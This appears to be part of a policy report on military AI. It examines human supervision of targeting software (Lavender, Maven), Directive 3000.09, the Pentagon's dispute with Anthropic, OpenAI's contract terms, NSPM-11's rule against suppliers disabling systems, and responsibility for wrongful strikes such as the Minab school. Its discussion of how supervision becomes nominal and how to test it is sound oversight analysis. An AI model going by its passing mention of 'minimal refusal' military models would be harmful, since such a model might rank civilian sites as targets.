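The Navy's failure was much deadlier. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

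Relying more on people therefore replaced one kind of error with another. But two disasters 15 years apart are too little evidence to tell which approach is safer, and the Army has a practical reason to prefer speed, since ballistic missiles leave very little time. The Navy's scepticism also has limits. Under a 1991 training manual, sailors should get other aircraft to look at a contact that does not answer an identification query. If there is too little time, though, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is much how the Patriot crew reasoned.

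People also make such mistakes without AI. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions, but thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions.

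### The dispute over Lavender

Patriot and Aegis crews judge radar tracks one at a time, whereas the argument over Gaza is about supervising a list of thousands of people. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published in April 2024 by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used software of that name to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for attack. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the software marked as many as 37,000 people, that about 10% of its choices were errors, and that officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind those choices. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

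The army denied most of this. In a written reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use AI that identifies members of armed groups. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A film called *NAZA* revived the accusations in September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* then reported that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

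Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent about the software, which brings together data on individuals. They differ mainly over what analysts did next. The army's reply describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if units were not following the directives.

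In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues judge that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. However, the officer in Abraham's article chose to spend 20 seconds, and the article does not describe a time limit. If commanders set a low threshold for marking people, their choice mattered more than anything an analyst did at the screen.

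An army could have reviewed all 37,000 names with some care, so the length of the list alone does not show whether supervisors exercised judgment. At 20 seconds per name, the review would take one person about 206 hours. At 20 minutes per name, it would take about 12,300 hours, which 35 analysts could manage in five weeks of ten-hour days. In the opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) objects instead that the laws of war apply to each attack separately and so reveal little about the total harm when software produces targets by the thousand. This objection would apply even if analysts had checked every target properly.

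Nobody outside the army can establish how long a typical review took, how often analysts rejected a name or how the 10% error rate was measured. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems. Even careful review would help little if the underlying data were poor. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

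### Signs that supervision has become nominal

An assessor with access to a unit's records can look for four signs that suggest its supervisors are not exercising judgment, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors approve nearly everything | The software is very accurate | Compare the refusal rate with a separately measured error rate |
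| Each decision takes seconds | Commanders made the main judgment earlier, as in missile defence | Find out what they decided earlier, and when |
| Supervisors see only the software's own evidence | Someone verified the target before the request arrived | Ask who did so, and from what source |
| The records contain no refusals | The unit does not record them | Plant false targets in exercises |

An assessor cannot interpret supervisors' approval rate without knowing how often the software is wrong. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of its recommendations and supervisors refuse a share *r*, they can catch at most *r* ÷ *e* of the errors, because each refusal can catch at most one error. Suppose supervisors approve 99% of 1,000 recommendations and refuse the other 10. If 100 of the recommendations are wrong, the supervisors approve at least 90 wrong ones, which is alarming. If only one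 is wrong, a single refusal could catch it, so the same approval rate would be unremarkable.

The time per decision depends on how many requests arrive together. If six of the tank drones ask for permission at once and the tanks will reach a forest in a minute, the operator has ten seconds for each, about as long as participants had to look at each aircraft in the survey experiments. A limit on simultaneous requests would give the operator more time but would let some tanks escape. More time is not enough by itself, though. In a case the Georgetown study describes, managers had more than seconds to decide but still trusted faulty accounting software, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British post offices.

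Extra time helps only if the supervisor has evidence to check besides the AI's output. In one procedure The Cove proposes for Australian units, the legal adviser asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". For the tank drones, this evidence could be a live picture from a separate reconnaissance drone. A second image from the attacking drone would add little, because the same software has already interpreted that drone's view. The Cove also suggests having a second officer approve riskier strikes and recording, for each AI-recommended strike, the model, its confidence score and the evidence people used to verify the target.

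Trainers could test supervisors directly by slipping pictures of tractors labelled as tanks into the operators' feed during exercises and counting the refusals. If operators refuse 30 out of 30 planted tractors, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 10%, by the rule from weapons testing (3 ÷ *n*). Trainers should keep the false targets rare among real ones, because people who expect frequent errors watch more closely than they would in combat. They also need to count the real tanks that operators refuse, or a unit could pass by refusing everything.

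None of this works once the drones lose their link, so an assessor would have to examine the decision to launch instead. The useful records would show whether anyone checked the 20-minute-old sighting against another source, what the commander knew about civilians in the wider area, and whether the unit had ever called off a launch because a sighting was too old.

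## Applying the rules to software that recommends targets

In the tank example so far, the drones have carried the software that recognises tanks. That software could instead run on a server at headquarters, search satellite pictures and drone video for the formation, mark it on a map and suggest which drones to send. It would then be a decision-support system, which proposes targets or plans to people but does not itself release a weapon. Most rules about autonomous weapons do not apply to such systems.

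### Why a recommendation falls outside the directive

A program that marks the tanks and waits for an officer is not autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because it only identifies potential targets, while the officer selects one and a drone or gun crew engages it. The program is not semi-autonomous either, because that category covers only weapons.

The testing rules for the same software can depend on whether it runs on the weapon. If a drone carries a neural network that labels vehicles as tanks, and its operator chooses which one to attack, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon must test it against realistic countermeasures and again after software changes. If engineers move the network to a server, and the operator sends the coordinates to an ordinary guided missile, the Pentagon may not have to test the network this way, even though it makes the same mistakes.

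Whether the directive covers software that recommends targets depends on what counts as a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms includes a weapon's related equipment in its definition, so the directive would probably cover a program that served only one type of missile. A program that serves every unit in a region is harder to link to any particular weapon.

Several other rules apply to the program or to the people who use it:

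- The law of war requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a label from the software is not enough if the officer could also check a live picture.
- Directive 3000.09 still governs the weapon that carries out the strike.
- The Pentagon's ethical principles cover all its military AI.
- NSPM-11 requires testing of AI throughout the national security agencies.
- In Britain, JSP 936 applies in full, because it covers AI at every level of autonomy.

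It is less certain whether this software needs legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and a program that determines which vehicles an army considers attacking could reasonably count as a means or method. But the United States is not a party to the protocol, and the review that Directive 3000.09 requires is for weapons.

In NSPM-11, the White House also ordered two documents that could fill some of this gap: a policy on governing AI in national security systems, due by 3 September 2026, and a set of standard testing methods, due a month later. They matter more because the memorandum rescinded the guidance associated with its predecessor. Officials may keep the testing methods secret, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

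### What Maven does between sensor and strike

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It puts feeds from satellites, drones and other sensors on a shared map, where recognition software marks objects that may be targets. Staff decide which objects to examine further, compare the weapons that could hit them, and pass approved targets to the unit that will fire. Maven helps with every step up to the decision to attack, but a person makes that decision and a separate weapon carries it out.

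CSIS describes Maven as intelligence and targeting software. It gives commanders a common picture of the enemy, but its designers did not intend it to plan missions, keep aircraft out of one another's way or direct thousands of drones at once. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans. CSIS considers it effectively the backbone of the effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, although each service is still building its own version. Becoming a program of record does not change how Directive 3000.09 applies to Maven.

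The US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 war with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and staff may have prepared some targets long before the war. Even a careful officer can approve a bad target if the underlying information is out of date, and press reports give outdated information as one cause of the strike on a school in Minab.

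### The proposal to count software as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in their paper for CSIS that readers of Directive 3000.09 focus on the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software that commands one. They want the Pentagon to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

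The CSIS definition is most useful for a headquarters program that picks a tank and orders a drone to hit it with no person involved. A manufacturer could argue that the drone only follows orders and the program is not a weapon, so neither is an autonomous weapon. The directive already rules out part of this argument, because a drone that takes its targets from a program instead of a person is not semi-autonomous. But it does not make clear whether officials should review the drone, the program or both together. Under the CSIS definition, they would have to review the program, whatever munitions it commanded.

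It is less clear whether the definition covers a planner whose output a person always approves. If the planner has no electronic connection to a weapon, it cannot engage anything, so the definition does not cover it. If it can transmit a firing order, and only a software setting holds that order until an officer clicks "approve", it is capable of engaging by itself, so the definition would cover it even if nobody ever changed the setting. The British government objected to a test of this kind because the test disregards the controls around a system. That objection is weaker here, since someone could remove the control in seconds without altering any equipment.

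Bondar and Mande also claim more broadly that their change would bring in any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include the approved planner, but also a program that translates intercepted radio messages or schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. The definition itself does not support such a broad reading. Senior officials could not review every such program without delaying the ones that most need their attention.

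Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, would fall under the proposed definition if programmers automated the commander's decision whether to attack, even if they changed nothing else. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map, and it now helps units coordinate drones, tell friend from foe and analyse live video with AI. A typical strike with one small drone still takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Delta therefore falls outside the definition when units use it this way.

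The Pentagon could keep its definition of an autonomous weapon and add a separate category for software that recommends people or objects to attack. Maven would then be subject to review without being classified as a weapon.

### What a review of targeting software would test

A drone's error rate can be measured by counting what it hits, but a recommender's errors reach the battlefield only through people. Reviewers would therefore have to test the software and its users together. For example, suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 5% of them are wrong:

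| | Officers working carefully | Officers working in a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Share that officers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong targets approved | 10 | 30 |

These invented figures show why testing the program alone could be misleading. The software is the same in both columns, but officers approve three times as many wrong targets when rushed. Reviewers could plant false targets, as in exercises for drone operators, and run the trial at the pace staff expect in wartime.

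Reviewers would also want to know whether the program displays the age and source of each sighting. In the tank example, an officer who sees "20 minutes old, one scout" is more likely to ask for another look than one who sees only a red symbol on a map. Reviewers should check whether any setting bypasses approval, and repeat the review if engineers replace the model or connect a new kind of weapon. CSIS would add systematic analysis after each mission, along with tools that trace how a model reached a decision.

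CSIS also wants the military to own this layer of software, partly so that the decisions of a company's chief executive cannot affect it. The Pentagon had faced this problem a few months earlier.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreed to develop military versions of their AI for the Pentagon, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records.

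In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued against autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

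The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier may have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to the company's usage limits. A phone call would be impractical during a missile attack. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond those limits.

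The Pentagon is right that a company is poorly placed to decide which lawful weapons a country may use, because voters cannot remove its executives. But Anthropic was warning about a defect in its own product, and a developer often knows more about a model's failures than its customers do. In principle, the tests in Directive 3000.09 should catch an unreliable model without a ban in the contract. However, the results of the senior reviews are secret, so Anthropic had little way of knowing whether the tests would catch one.

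The dispute does not seem to have been about software that recommends targets to people. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Neither of the two prohibited uses clearly covers a system like Maven as long as people approve each strike.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The label is intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, so it was hard to reconcile with the second threat, which implied that the company was essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's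 products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Preliminary ruling for Anthropic |
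| 8 April | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | For Anthropic on nearly all claims |
| 25 September | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) compares the first two rulings. In April, the appeals judges considered the risk of interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war more serious than the financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

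In August the California court found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had given it no proper chance to respond. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

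The D.C. Circuit dealt with a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. The Pentagon could therefore lose in California and still keep Anthropic out under that Act. The courts based their rulings on the government's powers over its suppliers, so an assessor can't use them to judge whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

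On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the replacement was nearly complete for classified work. But the California court cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

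### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is that nobody may use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower. It bars the Pentagon from using the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

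That condition may mean the clause prohibits very little. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* found no regulation of autonomous weapons other than Pentagon policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09. The directive still requires human judgment after officials have approved a weapon that selects its own targets, but it is hard to find a policy that requires human control. Read literally, the clause therefore allows almost everything the directive allows.

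OpenAI relies on other safeguards. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it controls, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This is true of the tank drones after their radio link fails, since they can no longer reach a server. But while the link works, a model in the cloud could choose which tanks to attack and send each drone its orders. The cloud-only rule would not prevent this, although OpenAI's filters might.

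The company also says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so weakening the directive later would not loosen the contract. But in the published wording, the directive's date, 25 January 2023, appears only in a sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI therefore has a good case that the contract preserves the current testing rules, but a weaker one that it preserves the current rules on human involvement.

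On 2 March the two sides added that the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". An agency that collected Americans' messages while looking for foreign ones could say the collection was unintentional.

The Pentagon's standard phrase, "any lawful use", contains no separate limit on autonomy. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so a use can break it and still be lawful. The officers involved would be disobeying the department's rules, but a supplier whose contract contained only the standard phrase might have no grounds for complaint. That would change if Congress passed the Senate committee's proposal to require the review of autonomous weapons by law, because skipping the review would then be unlawful.

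A model can also restrict its users by refusing requests. The Intercept obtained a contract document that describes versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and the signed contract does not contain the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon has blacked out the corresponding text in the agreement of 27 February. The public record therefore does not show how often OpenAI's military models refuse requests. Officers would struggle to use targeting software that refused to discuss targets, but a model trained to refuse as little as possible might also rank a hospital as a target instead of refusing.

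### NSPM-11 and the power to switch a system off

In June the White House turned the Pentagon's concern about suppliers into a general rule. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear from the wording whether approval could also allow a company to prevent use of, disable or degrade a system. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well as modifying.

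On the facts in the California case, Claude already met this technical requirement, because Anthropic could not access a model after delivering it. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to fit with the rule, because the company runs and updates the filters and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. On the White House's reading, filters that the Pentagon approved in advance are probably acceptable, but a new filter that blocked targeting requests during a war without approval would not be.

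The rule covers what a company is able to do to a system, so it does not clearly prohibit a written limit on use. But the Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The text refers more vaguely to a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. A limit the government accepted in the contract is not obviously such conduct, though a supplier may not want to risk its contract to find out. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example when an operation depends on the supplier.

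### What "fully autonomous" means in each text

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they oppose fully autonomous weapons, but they draw the boundary differently. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) uses "fully autonomous weapons" for Anthropic's limit, while the court order uses "lethal autonomous warfare", and neither source defines its term. OpenAI's argument about the cloud implies that a fully autonomous weapon is one that carries its own model. The Pentagon's directive defines "autonomous" but has no higher grade called "fully autonomous", and NSPM-11 does not use the term.

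The table applies the texts to the headquarters planner in the tank example, first with an officer who approves each strike and then without one.

| Text | Limit on autonomous weapons | Planner with approval | Planner without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Apparently allowed | Prohibited |
| "Any lawful use" | None beyond the law | Allowed | Allowed if lawful, although Directive 3000.09 still binds the Pentagon |
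| OpenAI's contract | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where human control is required | Allowed | Uncertain |
| NSPM-11 | None, but the AI must be controllable | Allowed | Depends on whether people can monitor and correct it, and on the revised directive |

A contract could avoid the phrase by describing the function. For example, it could prohibit a model from sending a firing order for any target that a named officer has not approved. This clause would apply equally to a drone and a server, and an auditor could check compliance by comparing the firing orders in the system's logs with the officers' approvals.

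## Assigning responsibility for what the system does

Suppose the tank drones keep searching after the radio link fails, and one dives on a farmer's lorry and kills two people. The unit's records show who approved the launch and which software the drones were running, but they don't establish who is responsible for the deaths, because "responsible" has at least four meanings and official texts on military AI seldom specify which one applies.

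A person has a duty if a rule, an order or a post gives them a task, such as checking how old a sighting is. If they do it badly, the service can hold them accountable, for example by reprimanding them or removing them from command. A criminal conviction requires a prohibited act and usually proof that the accused meant to cause the harm or knowingly took an unjustified risk. Even if no court convicts anyone, the state must answer for any breach of international law by its armed forces, normally by paying compensation.

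A military can discipline its members for an attack without prosecuting them. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that its crew had mistaken for a Taliban-held building, and 42 people died. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but prosecuted none of them, because it held that an unintentional mistake was not a war crime. A state can also pay compensation without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

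### Duties in the military texts

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises or directs the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or operates one, to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the tank example, these could be three people: a brigade commander who authorises the attack, a company commander who orders the launch, and the soldier who carries it out. All three have the same duty, and the directive does not divide the blame among them.

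Other people have duties long before a launch. The services must design and test the weapon, and an under secretary oversees policy on training the troops who will use it. If the drone hit the lorry because nobody had tested it near farm vehicles, the failure began with the service that fielded it. The directive sets no penalties for any of these people. Penalties come from military law, under which a court-martial can convict someone of neglecting a duty.

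The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI and NATO's six cover much the same ground.

| Subject | US principles (2020) | NATO principles (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | Lawfulness: follow national and international law |
| People | Responsible: personnel use judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI | Responsibility and accountability: the same, with clear human responsibility |
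| Bias | Equitable: take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias mitigation: the same, including bias in datasets |
| Understanding | Traceable: relevant staff understand the AI and can audit its methods, data and documentation | Explainability and traceability: AI is understandable and open to review |
| Testing | Reliable: AI has well-defined uses, and testing continues throughout its life | Reliability: the same, using NATO or national certification |
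| Control | Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Governability: the same, with appropriate interaction between people and machines |

The American list has no principle on law, but this makes little difference because another part of the directive requires compliance with the law of war. Traceability matters for assigning responsibility because, without a record of what the drone detected and which software version it ran, investigators could not tell whether the commander or the tester had been careless. Neither list assigns responsibility to a particular rank or post.

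Britain's JSP 936 names specific posts, such as the Responsible AI Senior Officers and the officials who approve projects. The people in these posts are responsible for the approval and the evidence behind it. The officer who orders a strike is responsible under ordinary service law, as with any other weapon. An inquiry into the lorry might therefore have to examine both the officer who ordered the launch and an official who signed the approval two years earlier.

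China's position paper of December 2021 treats humans as ultimately responsible for military AI, but doesn't specify which humans. It asks states to create ways of holding people accountable and to train operators. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including China, Russia and the United States, had already endorsed a principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". That principle rules out holding only the software responsible, but lets each state choose which people are accountable.

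In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House calls accountability a central pillar of NSPM-11 and describes a chain of command running from the American people to the soldier. But the clause that makes commanders accountable refers to "these obligations", which the White House lists just before it: no censorship, no ideological bias, no unlawful surveillance, and respect for Americans' civil liberties. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the clause the same way in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A commander whose drone kills a foreign farmer would not breach this clause, and accountability for the use of force still comes from the directive and from military law.

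### Command responsibility

Officers often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander answers for everything the unit does. The Cove uses it in roughly this sense when it describes an Australian commander who must take responsibility for target recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed". The term is much narrower in international criminal law.

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make commanders prevent violations by the people under their control, stop those that occur and report them. Under Article 86, a superior who does not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish a subordinate's breach can face criminal or disciplinary action. The superior must have known about the breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it accepts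 the general doctrine. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this basis in 1945.

This doctrine is hard to apply to the lorry attack because it requires a breach by a subordinate. The soldier who launched the drones committed no crime, having followed a lawful order with no reason to expect an attack on a lorry. The drone cannot commit a crime either, since it has no intentions that a court could judge. Without a subordinate's breach, a prosecutor cannot use Article 86 against the commander.

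Treating the drone as the commander's subordinate would stretch the law, and the commander's duty to punish subordinates would make no sense, because nobody can court-martial a drone. It is also unnecessary in the worst cases. If a commander knows that the drones keep attacking lorries and launches them beside a busy road anyway, a prosecutor can charge the commander directly for the decision to launch.

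The doctrine still applies when a person misuses the weapon. An operator who adds civilian lorries to the target list out of revenge commits a crime, so a commander who sees the change in the logs and does nothing may also be liable.

A commander's knowledge and the unit's records therefore matter a great deal. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2001 that a commander is not liable under this doctrine merely for failing to look for information, so a unit that never records wrong attacks could protect its commander from liability. British courts apply a stricter test, taken from the statute of the International Criminal Court, under which commanders can be liable for what they should have known. The Cove's proposed review after each AI-recommended strike would help under either test, because it would show the commander the pattern of errors.

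### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty lies deeper than the wording of a treaty. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article on machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
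2. A machine that learns can act in ways its makers did not foresee, and makers who warned their customers about this have passed on the risk.
3. A commander decides to launch the machine but does not decide whom it attacks.
4. The machine decides whom to attack, but punishing it would be pointless because it cannot suffer.
5. So when the machine kills the wrong person, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

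Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. Sparrow argued that using these weapons is wrong because a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, whom adults do not fully control but who cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

The usual reply is that the commander controls the decision that matters, whether to release a weapon that might go wrong. Artillery crews do not know exactly where each shell will land, but people still hold them responsible for shelling a town. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argued that a commander can have enough control over an outcome to be responsible for it even when a machine makes the last choice. Marcus Schulzke (2013) pointed out that armies already share responsibility among the people who design operations, give orders and carry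 them out, and saw no reason to treat autonomous weapons differently.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) rejected Sparrow's demand. They thought that it mattered more whether a weapon spreads the risks of war fairly, and that governments should regulate its design accordingly. On their view, a drone that endangered civilians less than the alternatives could be acceptable even if nobody was to blame for a particular death.

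The tank example supports the first reply. The drones stop learning before launch, so they differ somewhat from the machines Matthias had in mind, and testers can measure how often they fail. With the invented figures used earlier, a commander who sends them across 25 square kilometres faces a 64% chance of at least one wrong attack. Nobody can predict which lorry they will hit, but a commander who has seen that figure can foresee a wrong attack, so it is fair to hold the commander responsible for taking the risk.

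That does not make the commander a criminal. The law of war allows attacks that are likely to kill some civilians if the expected harm is not excessive, and an honest, reasonable mistake is generally not a crime. So there can be a gap in criminal liability even when the other questions have clear answers. The same gap exists for ordinary bombs, but AI widens it in one respect, because the people who know how the software fails often work for the manufacturer or the test range, and the commander may never have seen their figures.

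### Blame on the nearest operator

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's cases the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. She discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both concentrated on operator error, although the design of the automation had contributed.

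Elish describes who gets blamed, while Matthias and Sparrow discuss who can fairly be blamed, so all three could be right. In the tank example, the soldier who launched the drones is the obvious person to blame because that soldier touched them last, but someone else chose the search area and the target list and supplied the 20-minute-old sighting. Armies do sometimes punish people higher in the chain of command. A general was punished after Kunduz, for example. The risk of unfair blame is probably greatest when the operator is the only person whose actions the system logs.

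A fair inquiry into the lorry would reach different people depending on the facts:

| What investigators find | Who should answer | How |
|---|---|---|
| The commander knew the error rate and ordered the wide search without considering nearby farms | The commander | Discipline; prosecution if the expected harm was clearly excessive |
| The service had never tested the drones near farm vehicles | The officials who certified the testing | Discipline |
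| An operator deliberately added lorries to the target list, and the commander knew | Both of them | Prosecution, with command responsibility for the commander |
| Everyone took reasonable care, and the drone made a rare error | Perhaps nobody | The state can offer payment, but it may not have broken the law |

The state would have to answer in the first three cases if the attack broke the law of war, whatever happened to the individuals.

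### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

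According to the technology scholar Kevin Baker, the school had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, but not since 2016 at the latest. American planners apparently still listed it as military. By 11 March, The New York Times (2026) was reporting that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. According to the newspaper, Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest.

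Later reports, mostly from unnamed officials, suggest several failures. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that staff had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review also blamed reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. A hurried team could both rely too much on a system and ignore its alerts, by trusting the target list and skipping the warnings attached to it.

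Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Even if both statements are true, they don't settle much about who is responsible, because software can work as designed and still pass on a ten-year-old mistake, and the person who makes the final decision may see only what the software displays.

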